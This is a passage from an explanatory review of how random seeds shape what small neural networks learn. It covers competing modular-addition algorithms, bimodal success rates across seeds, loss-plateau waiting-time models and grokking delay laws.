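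Networks at the same stage can also encode the same information differently. Zhang and Li trained three LSTMs and three GRUs on only even rearrangements of five objects, and all six went through a stage in which they tracked the positions of two of the objects. The three GRUs and one LSTM encoded these positions in three dimensions of their activations, while the other two LSTMs used seven. To check that the networks used this information, Zhang and Li copied the activations in these dimensions from one sequence to another. Over the next 50 steps, 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions followed the copied positions.

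### The clock and the pizza

Whether two networks count as using different algorithms depends partly on how researchers describe them. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2023, mostly over small networks trained on modular addition and related tasks. The dispute concerns universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits (groups of components that together carry out a computation).

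In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied networks that combine the elements of a mathematical group, tasks that include modular addition and rearranging objects. They could describe the whole family of circuits that networks learn on these tasks, but which circuits a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to do modular addition. Both place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The "clock" method adds the angles of the two inputs, which requires multiplying their coordinates. The "pizza" method finds the point halfway between the two inputs, inside the circle, and works out the answer from that point's direction.

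The halfway point between two numbers does not always determine their sum. On a 12-hour clock, the centre is halfway between 3 and 9 and also halfway between 6 and 12, but 3 + 9 gives 12 while 6 + 12 gives 6. Networks resolve this ambiguity by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different arrangement, so that two inputs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

The difference shows up in the scores the network gives to possible answers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the pizza's score for answer c on one circle as:

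score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, and w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. The first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are and falls to zero when they are opposite. The second factor is largest when c is the correct answer. The clock's score has only the second factor.

The networks in this comparison also differed in design. Those associated with the clock could learn how much attention to give each input, while those associated with the pizza always gave both inputs equal attention. The designs, rather than the seeds, could therefore explain the two methods, although Zhong and colleagues also found both methods within a single network.

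### Whether the solutions share one algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to using the Chinese Remainder Theorem to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

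Each neuron in the networks responds to a group of answers that are close together on one of the circles. A single group contains many possible answers, but the groups from different circles overlap at the correct one. The number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this across transformers and simpler networks, though networks with one hidden layer and no learned input encoding use far more circles.

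On this account, some differences between seeds are only a matter of labelling. One network might place neighbouring numbers side by side on a circle, while another places them 11 steps apart. Renumbering the inputs makes the responses of a neuron in one network look the same as those of a neuron in the other. The networks use the same method, although their weights differ and they may use different sets of circles.

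Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger case against the distinction. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, then examined all the neurons for one circle together. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to these neurons, and the points formed the same disc. The clock network's activity also depended on the distance between the two inputs, which was supposed to be a distinguishing feature of pizza networks. They conclude that the clock, as originally described, does not occur naturally in practice.

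One design, which received the two inputs side by side instead of added together, did produce a different shape. Its activations needed four dimensions and formed a torus, the surface of a ring. The disc is a projection of this torus, so the two shapes are related, but the designs still differ in their representations even if they share an abstract algorithm.

Researchers can also disagree about networks trained in the same way. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions Chughtai and colleagues had used, but inferred a different algorithm. Different solutions in two papers may therefore come from the analysis rather than the seed, so comparing seeds requires applying the same tests to every run.

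The difference between the two permutation algorithms is harder to dismiss. Li, Guo and Andreas applied the same tests to all their models and found differences in the activations, the effects of patching and the errors. Both algorithms combine stretches that double in length, so they could be described as one abstract algorithm, but the runs would still fail differently. One kind gets the order wrong at lengths where it still gets the parity right, while the other starts getting both wrong at the same length.

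## When only some runs learn

The seed can also determine whether a network of a given design and size learns a task or fails completely. Three or five runs are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, so Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers at each of several sizes.

### Adding longer numbers

The main task was adding long numbers. The network wrote each sum from the last digit to the first, and extra symbols in the problem showed which digits lined up. The numbers had up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test, and an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. One series of networks had six layers and between 1 and 12 attention heads per layer. A second had eight heads per layer and between 1 and 12 layers. The researchers trained 200 seeds at each size.

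None of the smallest networks could add the longer numbers. At many larger sizes, accuracy was bimodal, with one cluster of successful runs and another of runs with low accuracy. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly at two heads per layer in the first series and at three layers in the second. Zhao and colleagues take these sizes to be the minimum capacity the task requires. Above them, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually with size, as did the average accuracy of those runs.

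In a second task, the network received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to count from one to the other. Sequence lengths went up to 30 in training and 60 in the test, and the researchers trained 250 seeds at each network size. All the single-layer networks failed the test, whatever their width. They counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, so ordinary validation data would not have revealed the problem.

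The minimum capacity reflects what this training procedure found, so a smaller network might still be able to represent a solution. Training could also succeed below the minimum, but only rarely. If 1% of runs succeeded, a set of 200 runs would have a 13% chance of containing no successes.

### The average of two clusters

When runs fall into two clusters, the average score depends on the share p of runs that succeed and on the typical score in each cluster.

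mean = p × success level + (1 − p) × failure level

Suppose 30% of runs succeed with 95% accuracy and the rest fail with 5%. The mean is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 5% = 32%, which no run scores. In a study with three seeds, all three runs would fail 34% of the time (0.7³), and researchers might conclude that networks of this size can't do the task. Another 44% of the time, one run would succeed and two would fail, and researchers could easily mistake the success for an outlier.

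The formula also shows how a gradual change can look sudden. If larger networks raise p from 0.4 to 0.6 and the two levels stay at 5% and 95%, the mean rises from 41% to 59%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 95%. Researchers who train one network per size will usually see a score close to the most common one. In the addition experiments, the most common accuracy jumped at a certain size while the mean rose more smoothly.

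A plot of one run per size can therefore take almost any shape. Among their 250 seeds on the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found one whose accuracy jumped at a particular size and another whose accuracy rose almost in a straight line. Networks of different sizes get unrelated initial weights from the same seed, so each curve is a series of separate draws. It jumps when one draw comes from the low cluster and the next from the high one.

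### Splits in language models

Pretraining dozens of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models. They replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with new random weights each time.

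When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most versions of the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored near 0%. Guessing would give 25%, so these models had not learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, the results were bimodal, with one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 versions scored around 25% or better. The model with 1.5 billion parameters was also bimodal, but at lower shares of MMLU data, and all its versions scored around 25% or better at 10%.

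The larger model trained for five epochs and the smaller one for two, so the extra training could explain some of the larger model's reliability. Reinitializing the last layers also only approximates independent pretraining. All 80 versions started with the same earlier layers, so they probably varied less than separately pretrained models would. But a model whose final layers have just been reinitialized may fail in ways that an ordinary run would not.

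Experiments with models trained from scratch avoid both problems with reinitialization. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using 80 seeds per setting. A network could learn the correct rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front ("My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"), or a simpler rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules fitted all the questions in the training data. On sentences that distinguish the rules, the three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger networks therefore applied one rule consistently, and the seed affected which one.

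The Pythia language models show a similar pattern. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten seeds at each of five sizes on a prompt that repeats a string of symbols but leaves off the last one. Some of the smaller models never learned to supply the missing symbol, while all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Fewer models succeed when they have to get more prompts right, and only seven of the ten largest solved every prompt in a wider set of copying problems.

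### The mirage objection

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many improvements in language models only look sudden because of all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a 40-digit sum right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability rises slightly, from 95% to 99%, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 13% to 67%. The same effect could separate runs with similar abilities into distinct clusters of scores.

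To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure. The loss on a symbol is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct one, so it has no cutoff between right and wrong. For each test problem, they took the highest loss on any symbol in the answer, then averaged over the problems:

error = average over problems of (highest loss on any symbol)

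They used the highest loss because averaging over all the symbols would hide the rare mistakes. The addition runs still formed two clusters, but the counting runs did so less clearly. Even in the setting with the clearest split, only 25% of runs failed, and their errors formed a low, wide peak.

For the language models, they used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how badly a set of scores fits any distribution with a single peak. Let F(x) be the share of runs that score x or less, and let G(x) be the same quantity for a single-peaked distribution. Then:

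dip = smallest, over all choices of G, of the largest gap |F(x) − G(x)|

A large dip means that even the best single-peaked distribution fits poorly. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on 10% MMLU data, the loss on MMLU was significantly bimodal (p-value < 0.001). The loss on question formation was also significantly bimodal. The language models' training loss had a single, nearly symmetric peak, so the split was specific to the task.

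These results rule out a hard cutoff as the only cause of the clusters, but they don't show that the networks differ in kind internally. If an internal quantity follows a single bell curve, converting it to a probability pushes high values towards 1 and low values towards 0, which can produce two peaks. Behaviour could therefore split into clusters even if probe scores vary smoothly.

### Runs that fail to train

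In the addition and counting experiments, failed runs fitted their training data and broke down only on longer problems. A run can also do badly on the training task itself. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a language model with the GPT-2 small architecture from eight seeds, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. Five runs converged to similar results and three did not.

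| Measure | Five converged runs | Three failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 19.0 to 19.7 | 21.6 to 39.5 |
| Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word | 24.8% to 27.4% | 15.2% to 21.4% |
| Legibility score | 33.6% to 38.4% | 40.7% to 49.2% |
| Effective independent directions in early layers | 98 to 107 | 30 to 46 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. The converged runs are tightly grouped, but the failed runs, with perplexities of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, are spread out. The mixture formula still works if the failure level is set to the average of the failed runs, though no failed run is typical.

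The failed models looked easier to interpret. All three scored higher than all five converged models on legibility, which measures how well a unit's weights identify the eight words or word fragments that activate it most. Oskin attributes this to a collapse in the early layers, which left less variety to predict. In two of the failed models, the representations of different words at one layer varied along only about one or two effective directions, out of a possible 768.

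A researcher who compared these models by legibility alone would have picked the broken ones. Oskin reports a legibility gap between this design and others, and including even one broken model would have shrunk that gap by about a third. He therefore separated the eight runs by quality before calculating any legibility scores, and published the results for all of them.

Eight runs of a modified design, which also had an extra training objective, all converged. This is weak evidence that the modified design is more reliable. If both designs were equally likely to fail, all three failures would still occur in the original eight runs 10% of the time.

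### Excluding failed runs

A study of how working networks operate can reasonably exclude failed runs, but its conclusions then apply only to runs that work, so it also has to report the share that failed. Excluding runs because a probe found no board representation would be worse, since only runs with one would remain and the estimated probability of forming one would always be 100%.

Excluding failed runs can reverse a comparison. In the counting task, making the networks wider first lowered their mean accuracy and then raised it. Among runs with at least 50% accuracy, the mean rose with width throughout. The initial fall in the overall mean came entirely from a smaller share of runs reaching 50%. Someone who kept only the successful runs would conclude that extra width always helped, even at sizes where it made success less likely.

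### World representations near the threshold

Zhao and colleagues measured behaviour but didn't probe for a hidden state, so a failed network might lack the state or might encode it without using it. No published study appears to have probed a changing world state, such as a game board, across dozens of seeds at a size where only some runs learn it. Brodjian and colleagues probed the board in only three seeds per game, and Zhang and Li used 36 seeds per depth but trained their networks to output the state directly.

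The closest study, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026), uses a map that doesn't change. Yang and Park trained 278 seeds of a six-layer transformer on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements never included a city's coordinates. They then trained each network on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. The four cities in each training example were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, and the test mixed the two regions.

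The networks' losses after the first stage fell within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Yang and Park counted a network as generalizing if it scored above 20.5%, slightly more than the best result from control networks whose original training had never linked the two regions. By this standard, 62 of the 278 runs (22%) generalized.

These scores seem to form one peak with a long tail, rather than two clusters like the addition scores. Of the runs, 216 scored at or below 20.5%, 47 between 20.5% and 30%, 12 between 30% and 40%, and 3 at 40% or above. The success rate therefore depends heavily on the cutoff. It is 22% with a cutoff of 20.5%, 5.4% with a cutoff of 30%, and 1.1% with a cutoff of 40%. If there were two well-separated clusters, moving the cutoff within the gap would barely change the rate.

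Linear probes could not predict which runs would succeed. A probe's accuracy at recovering the cities' coordinates after the first stage had a correlation of at most 0.16 with the network's accuracy on the mixed test, so it explained less than 3% of the variation. But when Yang and Park trained two poor networks to match the internal activations of one of the best, their accuracy rose from below 10% to 28% and 27%. Training them to match its outputs instead left both at 7%. The representation therefore seems to affect what a network can learn next through some property that the coordinate probe does not measure.

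*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), which introduced the city data, compared three seeds for each training task. The maps varied somewhat between seeds, but their general shape depended recognizably on the task. Three seeds were enough to show this pattern, but too few to show how rarely a map supports the later task.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied a task that comes closer to tracking a changing state. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, they trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses was valid. A network could fit the training data by checking only that the string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or by also checking that they were properly nested. Proper nesting requires that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right, so the running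 difference between them acts as a hidden state.

All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data, but their results fell into clusters on strings that distinguish the two rules. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed and the training settings, but none with one layer learned the nesting rule. Some of the deeper networks, but none of the one-layer networks, had attention heads that marked the points where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule.

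This fits the idea that a network needs some minimum capacity to form an internal representation, but each combination of settings had only 15 runs. The heads also didn't reliably indicate how a network worked. When Li, Kaufmann and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, networks with one type of nesting-related head followed the nesting rule less often, while those with another type followed it more often. A network can therefore contain a structure that tracks the hidden state without using it to apply the rule.

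The mixture formula also applies to probe scores, but the failure level would be well above zero. Suppose successful Othello networks have a Probe Skill of 0.975, and failed ones score 0.792, the same as a probe on the raw moves. If 30% succeed, the mean is 0.85, which could easily be mistaken for a slightly imprecise board representation in every network. The success rates and minimum sizes from addition or counting don't carry over, because they depend on the task and the training procedure.

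Failures may also be easier to spot in standard Othello. A network that can't work out which discs flip will often predict illegal moves, so its training loss should be noticeably higher. Failures are more likely to go unnoticed when a shortcut fits the training data, as it did in the parentheses and question-formation tasks.

Researchers could measure how often a world representation forms by training small Othello networks at several depths, with many seeds at each depth, and then probing and editing every network. Training would need to last long enough that slow runs don't count as failures. The one-layer Othello network of Hazineh and colleagues suggests that the minimum network size for decoding a representation may differ from the minimum for editing it.

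## Why the time of formation is random

A run that has no world representation when training stops may have failed or may only be slow. Small transformers often go through a plateau, a stretch of training when the loss hardly falls, before the loss suddenly drops. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) finds this pattern at several depths, widths and numbers of attention heads, and with two optimizers. In a simple model of why the plateau's length could differ between seeds, each run starts with a tiny, random amount of the useful feature. This amount grows exponentially, so runs that start with less have longer plateaus.

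### Growth from a chance start

Suppose a feature has to pass through two layers, with strength u in the first and v in the second. Its effect on the output is the product uv, so the loss barely changes while both are small. Under gradient descent, u grows at a rate proportional to v, and v at a rate proportional to u. Their average, a, therefore grows exponentially:

a(t) = a0 × exp(λt)

Here a0 is the chance overlap between the random starting weights and the useful feature, and λ is the growth rate per step. The sign of a0 doesn't matter, because flipping the signs of both u and v leaves their product unchanged. The feature reaches a threshold a* at

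t = (1/λ) ln(a*/|a0|)

Now suppose that a0 follows a normal distribution across seeds, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Writing a0 as s × z, where z is a standard normal number, splits the waiting time into two parts:

t = (1/λ) ln(a*/s) − (1/λ) ln|z|

The first part is the same for every seed, and the second varies randomly. The standard deviation of ln|z| is π/√8, or about 1.11, so the standard deviation of the waiting time is 1.11/λ, whatever the threshold is.

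With λ = 0.01 per step, a* = 1 and s = 0.001, the median wait is about 730 steps and the standard deviation is 111 steps. The middle 90% of runs take about 620 to 970 steps. The tail is longer on the slow side because a0 can be arbitrarily close to zero but is rarely more than two or three times s. About one run in 125 takes over 1,150 steps. If the starting overlaps were ten times smaller, every run would take 230 steps longer, but the spread would be the same.

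Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, derived a formula of this kind for a network with one hidden unit. The network has to find a hidden direction in an input with d dimensions, and its starting overlap has a standard deviation of 1/√d. The time it takes to remove a share f of the avoidable loss is

t = ln(fd/z² + 1 − f) / 2λ

For large d, this is the earlier formula with s = 1/√d and a* = √f, so the standard deviation is again 1.11/λ.

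The result assumes that λ is the same for every seed and constant over time. Brodjian and colleagues raised the learning rate over their first 2,000 steps, so any feature that formed in that period would have grown at an increasing rate.

The figure of 1.11/λ also assumes exponential growth, which depends on how many layers start small. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, analysed networks in which r layers start at a small scale ε. The first plateau lasts for a time proportional to log(1/ε) if r is 2, and to 1/ε^(r−2) if r is 3 or more. Halving ε adds a fixed delay if r is 2 but doubles the plateau if r is 3. The figure therefore applies only if r is 2.

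### Gradient noise and competing features

Each training step uses only a small batch of examples, which makes the growth noisy. Suppose every step adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Early noise grows along with the feature, so it matters far more than late noise, which has little effect. The feature then behaves as if it had started from a0 plus a normal random variable with variance of about σ²/(2λ). This sum is also normal, so the standard deviation of the waiting time is still 1.11/λ, but some of the randomness now comes from the data the run sees early on. *Exit asymptotics for small diffusion about an unstable equilibrium* (Bakhtin, 2008) proves more generally that, for weak noise of size ε, the time to leave an unstable point is (1/λ) ln(1/ε) plus a random term.

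The noise may matter little in practice. When Arnaboldi and colleagues repeated training from the same starting weights with different data, the escape time barely changed. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that induction heads in a language model kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the training samples during the period when the heads normally appear. So the jump doesn't seem to be triggered by a few particular batches.

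Noise can also slow the growth itself. In the model of Arnaboldi and colleagues, the growth rate is λ = 4(1 − 6γ) − 2γΔ, where γ is the learning rate and Δ is the variance of the label noise. This rate is per unit of time, and each unit covers fewer training steps as the learning rate rises. In training steps, the wait is shortest at a learning rate of 1/(12 + Δ), and raising the learning rate further lengthens it.

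Several features may also compete for the same role. If they all grow at the same rate, the one with the largest starting overlap forms, so the seed affects which feature forms as well as when. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves a similar result for the circles that networks use to add, showing that when all the circles start at equal strength, the one whose parts are initially best aligned comes to dominate.

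The winner is sometimes harder to predict. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) trained three-layer transformers that could build an induction head from any two of their layers. The starting weights determined which pair won, but one pair seemed to win only when a rival pair had a large starting weight, perhaps because that rival held back the third pair.

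An early solution can also delay a later one. Musat and colleagues prove that once a network has memorized common word pairs, the gradient for copying from context is multiplied by the share of cases that memorization gets wrong. If memorization gets 80% of cases right, the gradient falls to a fifth of its earlier size. Under plain gradient descent, λ would also fall to a fifth, so the remaining wait and its spread between seeds would both be five times as large.

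### Width and luck

A wider network has more chances of a good start. Suppose any one of n units can learn the feature, and all of them grow independently at the same rate. The waiting time then depends on the largest of n starting overlaps. With the numbers from the earlier example, this gives:

| Units | Median wait (steps) | Middle 90% of runs (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 730 | 620 to 970 |
| 10 | 630 | 590 to 680 |
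| 100 | 590 | 570 to 610 |

Extra width mostly removes the slow runs, since it is unlikely that every unit starts badly.

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, described width as a parallel search of this kind. In their task, n switches control a light, but only k of them have any effect, and flipping any of those k changes the light. The network has to learn which switches matter. They prove that gradient-based training needs enough of some mixture of data, compute, width and luck. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the condition for the hardest choice of switches is

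parameters × steps × examples > ½ × success probability × number of possible sets of k switches

A run with too little of the first three can therefore still succeed, but only rarely.

One explanation is that some neurons happen to start with the right connections. Suppose there are 50 switches, four of which matter, and each neuron is initially connected to a random 25. Each neuron then has only a 5.5% chance of being connected to all four, and the neurons that are need fewer examples to learn which switches matter. A network with ten neurons has a 43% chance of containing at least one such neuron, and a network with 100 has a 99.6% chance.

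Edelman and colleagues tested this with about 200,000 training runs, using network widths from 10 to 100,000 and up to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, with fewer examples and in fewer steps. More data sometimes made success rarer and slower.

Width can also reduce the spread when the units contribute jointly. In the model of Arnaboldi and colleagues, the escape time then depends on the sum of the squared starting overlaps, which varies less in relative terms as units are added. For large d, their formula implies that the standard deviation of the escape time falls from 1.11/λ with one unit to about 0.07/λ with 100. This fits the general result, cited in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026), that fluctuations around the behaviour of an infinitely wide network shrink as 1/√width. The average wait shortens much less, because width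 changes it only by a constant factor.

### Waiting times over three seeds

*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) measured the plateau on a task designed to produce one. The network reads a string of six characters that has K possible answers, followed by a two-character selector that determines which answer is correct. If it ignores the selector, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of 1/K, for a loss of ln K. The loss of a small four-layer transformer reached this value within a few hundred steps, stayed there for up to thousands of steps, and then dropped to nearly zero. Sahasrabudhe defined the waiting time as the first step at which the loss fell below half of ln K.

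The number of possible answers, K, sets the height of the plateau but doesn't seem to affect its length. With 10,000 training examples, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36. Its length grew with the dataset, from 450 steps for 3,000 examples to 8,750 for 36,000, roughly in proportion to the number of examples raised to the power 1.19.

Those figures come from a single seed. Sahasrabudhe also ran three seeds in each of several conditions, mostly at higher learning rates, and reports the nine conditions in which all three runs finished within 50,000 steps.

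| Examples | Learning rate | Mean wait (steps) | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 2,850 | 1,727 | 61% |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 3,250 | 2,295 | 71% |
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 2,183 | 504 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 5,950 | 2,299 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 9,867 | 3,838 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 8,533 | 1,893 | 22% |
| 20,000 | 0.002 | 5,750 | 1,316 | 23% |
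| 20,000 | 0.003 | 30,300 | 8,497 | 28% |
| 36,000 | 0.001 | 10,867 | 3,349 | 31% |

Each row is a rough estimate. If the true coefficient of variation were the same in all nine, the pooled estimate would be about 41%. Leaving out conditions with an unfinished run probably makes the spread look smaller than it is.

The simple model does not easily explain this much variation. In the worked example, the coefficient of variation was only 15%. For it to reach 41%, the starting overlap would have to be about an eighth of the threshold, but then the loss should have begun to fall much earlier than it did. Something else probably adds to the spread, such as growth rates that differ between seeds. Sahasrabudhe proposes that the weights wander until they find a gentle slope toward lower loss. Successive changes to the weights pointed in almost unrelated directions during the plateau, with a cosine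 similarity of about 0.04, which rose to about 0.8 when the loss dropped.

In the single-seed results, the waiting times for ten dataset sizes scatter by only about 8% around the fitted curve. Independent draws with a spread of 30% or more should have scattered much further. One possible reason is that reusing a seed gave all ten runs the same starting weights, which made them all tend to be early or all tend to be late. Another seed might then give a similar curve that is higher or lower throughout.

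More gradient noise seemed to lengthen the plateau. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 made the plateau 3.6 times as long, and the smallest batches needed 1.8 times as many examples as the best batch sizes. Both comparisons used one seed, so the smaller effect could be chance. The simple noise model predicts the opposite, because noise should help a feature start growing. The longer plateau would make sense if noise also lowers the growth rate, as it does in the model of Arnaboldi and colleagues.

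The network also began to use the selector well before the loss showed it. Shuffling the selectors between examples started to raise the loss about halfway through the waiting time. Two measures of the same run can therefore give very different onset times.

### When the seed barely matters

The data pushes every run towards some features from the first step, so these features can form without a large chance overlap at the start. If the push has a constant strength b, the feature behaves as if it had started at a0 + b/λ. In the worked example, a b/λ of 0.01 would be ten times a typical chance overlap. It would cut the median wait to about 460 steps and the standard deviation from 111 steps to about 10.

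The toy model in *The emergence of sparse attention* is an extreme case because the length of its training plateau depends only on the task, not on the seed. The network has to learn which item in a sequence matters and what to do with it. The two quantities that measure this learning start at exactly zero, but the network's attention is spread evenly over the items, which gives it a weak push towards the right answer. The length of the plateau is roughly proportional to √d × T × ln(√d × T), where T is the sequence length and d is the dimension of each item.

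Aoyama and colleagues found something similar in language models. They could predict when induction heads form from the batch size B and the context length C:

updates before onset = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

For batches of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Retraining six configurations with two more seeds each gave onset times that were close together. But small differences would have been hard to see, because the checkpoints around the predicted onsets were spaced 17% to 63% of the onset time apart. Large seed variation is therefore unlikely for this feature, in contrast to the selector task.

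### Averages of sudden jumps

Averaging over seeds can hide a plateau. Suppose five runs jump from 0% to 100% accuracy at 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000 steps. Their average is 20% after the first jump, 40% after the second, and reaches 100% at step 6,000. With more seeds, the jumps would blur into a smooth curve. A reader would conclude that the skill develops gradually over 4,000 steps, although each run acquired it in a single jump.

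For runs like these, the average curve shows the share of runs that have jumped, so its slope depends on how spread out the onset times are. To see how a single run learns, researchers can shift each curve so that step 0 is where that run crosses the threshold, and then average the shifted curves. For the five example runs, this average would jump at step 0.

Aligning the curves also tests the waiting-time model. If seeds differ only in their starting overlap, the shifted curves should coincide, since each run follows the same path after a different delay. If they differ in growth rate, some of the shifted curves will still rise faster than others.

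Aligning runs by onset can create a spike in the averaged curve even when accuracy rises gradually, because the first point above the threshold in a noisy curve is often an upward fluctuation. Finding the onset on one set of test games and averaging accuracy on another avoids this problem. Runs that never cross the threshold have no onset to align, so they have to be counted separately.

### World states learned in pieces

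A network may not learn all parts of a board at once. Suppose each of 60 squares had its own independent waiting time, distributed as in the worked example. The average onset across the squares would vary between seeds by only about 14 steps (111/√60). But the network would learn the last square after about 1,110 steps in a typical run, and after 970 to 1,370 steps in the middle 90% of runs. The score of a probe for the whole board would rise gradually with no single plateau, and the time it took to become nearly perfect would vary between seeds much more than the time it took to get halfway.

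Squares are unlikely to be independent, though, because the same computation can work out flips all over the board. In Sahasrabudhe's task, the network learned to use the selector for all its strings at around the same time. Halfway through the waiting time, it had learned none of 200 sampled strings to 80% accuracy, and by one and a half times the waiting time it had learned 87% to 99% of them. In a version with two selectors, the loss fell from the first plateau to nearly zero without levelling off at a point where the network used only one. But the networks that tracked rearranged objects learned in stages, often parity first and the exact order later, so each stage could have its own random delay.

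Even a single feature can form gradually. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked attention sinks, heads that direct much of their attention to the start of the text, in three language models. The sinks formed abruptly in one model but gradually in another with a different architecture trained on the same data, and in a third trained on different data. The waiting-time formula may not apply to features that form gradually.

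## How much the delay varies in grokking experiments

Grokking is generalization that occurs long after a network has fitted its training data. The standard example is modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. With 97 numbers there are 9,409 possible sums. In a typical experiment, researchers train a small transformer on 40% of them and test it on the rest. It reaches 99% accuracy on the training sums after about 200 steps, but its accuracy on the other sums stays low until around step 3,000, when it jumps to nearly 100%.

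Grokking is a useful model of how world representations form, because the network builds an internal structure that nobody labelled, such as the circles it uses to add. The experiments also take little compute. The 103 runs in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) took about 4.5 hours on one graphics card, far less than it takes to train a single Othello network.

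Grokking experiments are an imperfect model of the Othello networks for two reasons. A grokking network sees the same few thousand examples repeatedly, so it can memorize them, whereas the Othello networks made only about seven passes through millions of games. Grokking in these experiments also depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Truong and colleagues switched off weight decay in three runs once the network had memorized its training data, and kept the overall size of the weights constant in three others. None of these six runs grokked within 30,000 steps, but all three ordinary runs did.

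### The first-passage law

A first-passage time is the time a quantity takes to reach a threshold for the first time. Truong and colleagues use V, the sum of the squares of all the network's weights. They propose that the network generalizes when V has shrunk from its value at memorization, V_mem, to a threshold V★:

delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V★) / (2κηλ)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay (in the previous section, λ was a growth rate). Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, which multiplies V by about 1 − 2ηλ, so on its own it would shrink V exponentially at a rate of 2ηλ. The gradient updates partly counteract this, and the constant κ corrects for them. For a one-layer transformer, κ is about 0.25, so the weights shrink at about a quarter of the speed they would under weight decay alone.

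With η = 0.001, λ = 1, κ = 0.252, V_mem = 11,800 and V★ = 2,500, the logarithm is 1.55 and the predicted delay is about 3,080 steps, compared with an observed delay of roughly 2,800. After fitting κ and V★ at this one setting, the researchers predicted the delays of 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. The delays spanned a 41-fold range, and the average error was 17.7%.

Much of that error could come from seed variation. The researchers report that grokking time at the fitted setting has a coefficient of variation of about 20%. If the times are normally distributed, even a law that predicts the average correctly would be off by about 16% on a typical run. But the ten runs at that setting came from two network designs and two tasks, so the 20% may include differences between designs and tasks as well as between seeds.

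They also report that κ, which describes how fast the weights shrink, had a coefficient of variation of 32% across 13 seeds. The delay is proportional to 1/κ, so it might be expected to vary just as much, but it can vary less if weights that shrink faster also have further to shrink. Errors in fitting κ would also add to its measured spread.

The 32% figure is doubtful because elsewhere the paper reports only three distinct runs of this network on addition at this setting, after duplicate records are removed. If the figure was calculated from three runs, its 95% interval is about 17% to 200%. Across 13 settings, the median coefficient of variation of κ was 14%.

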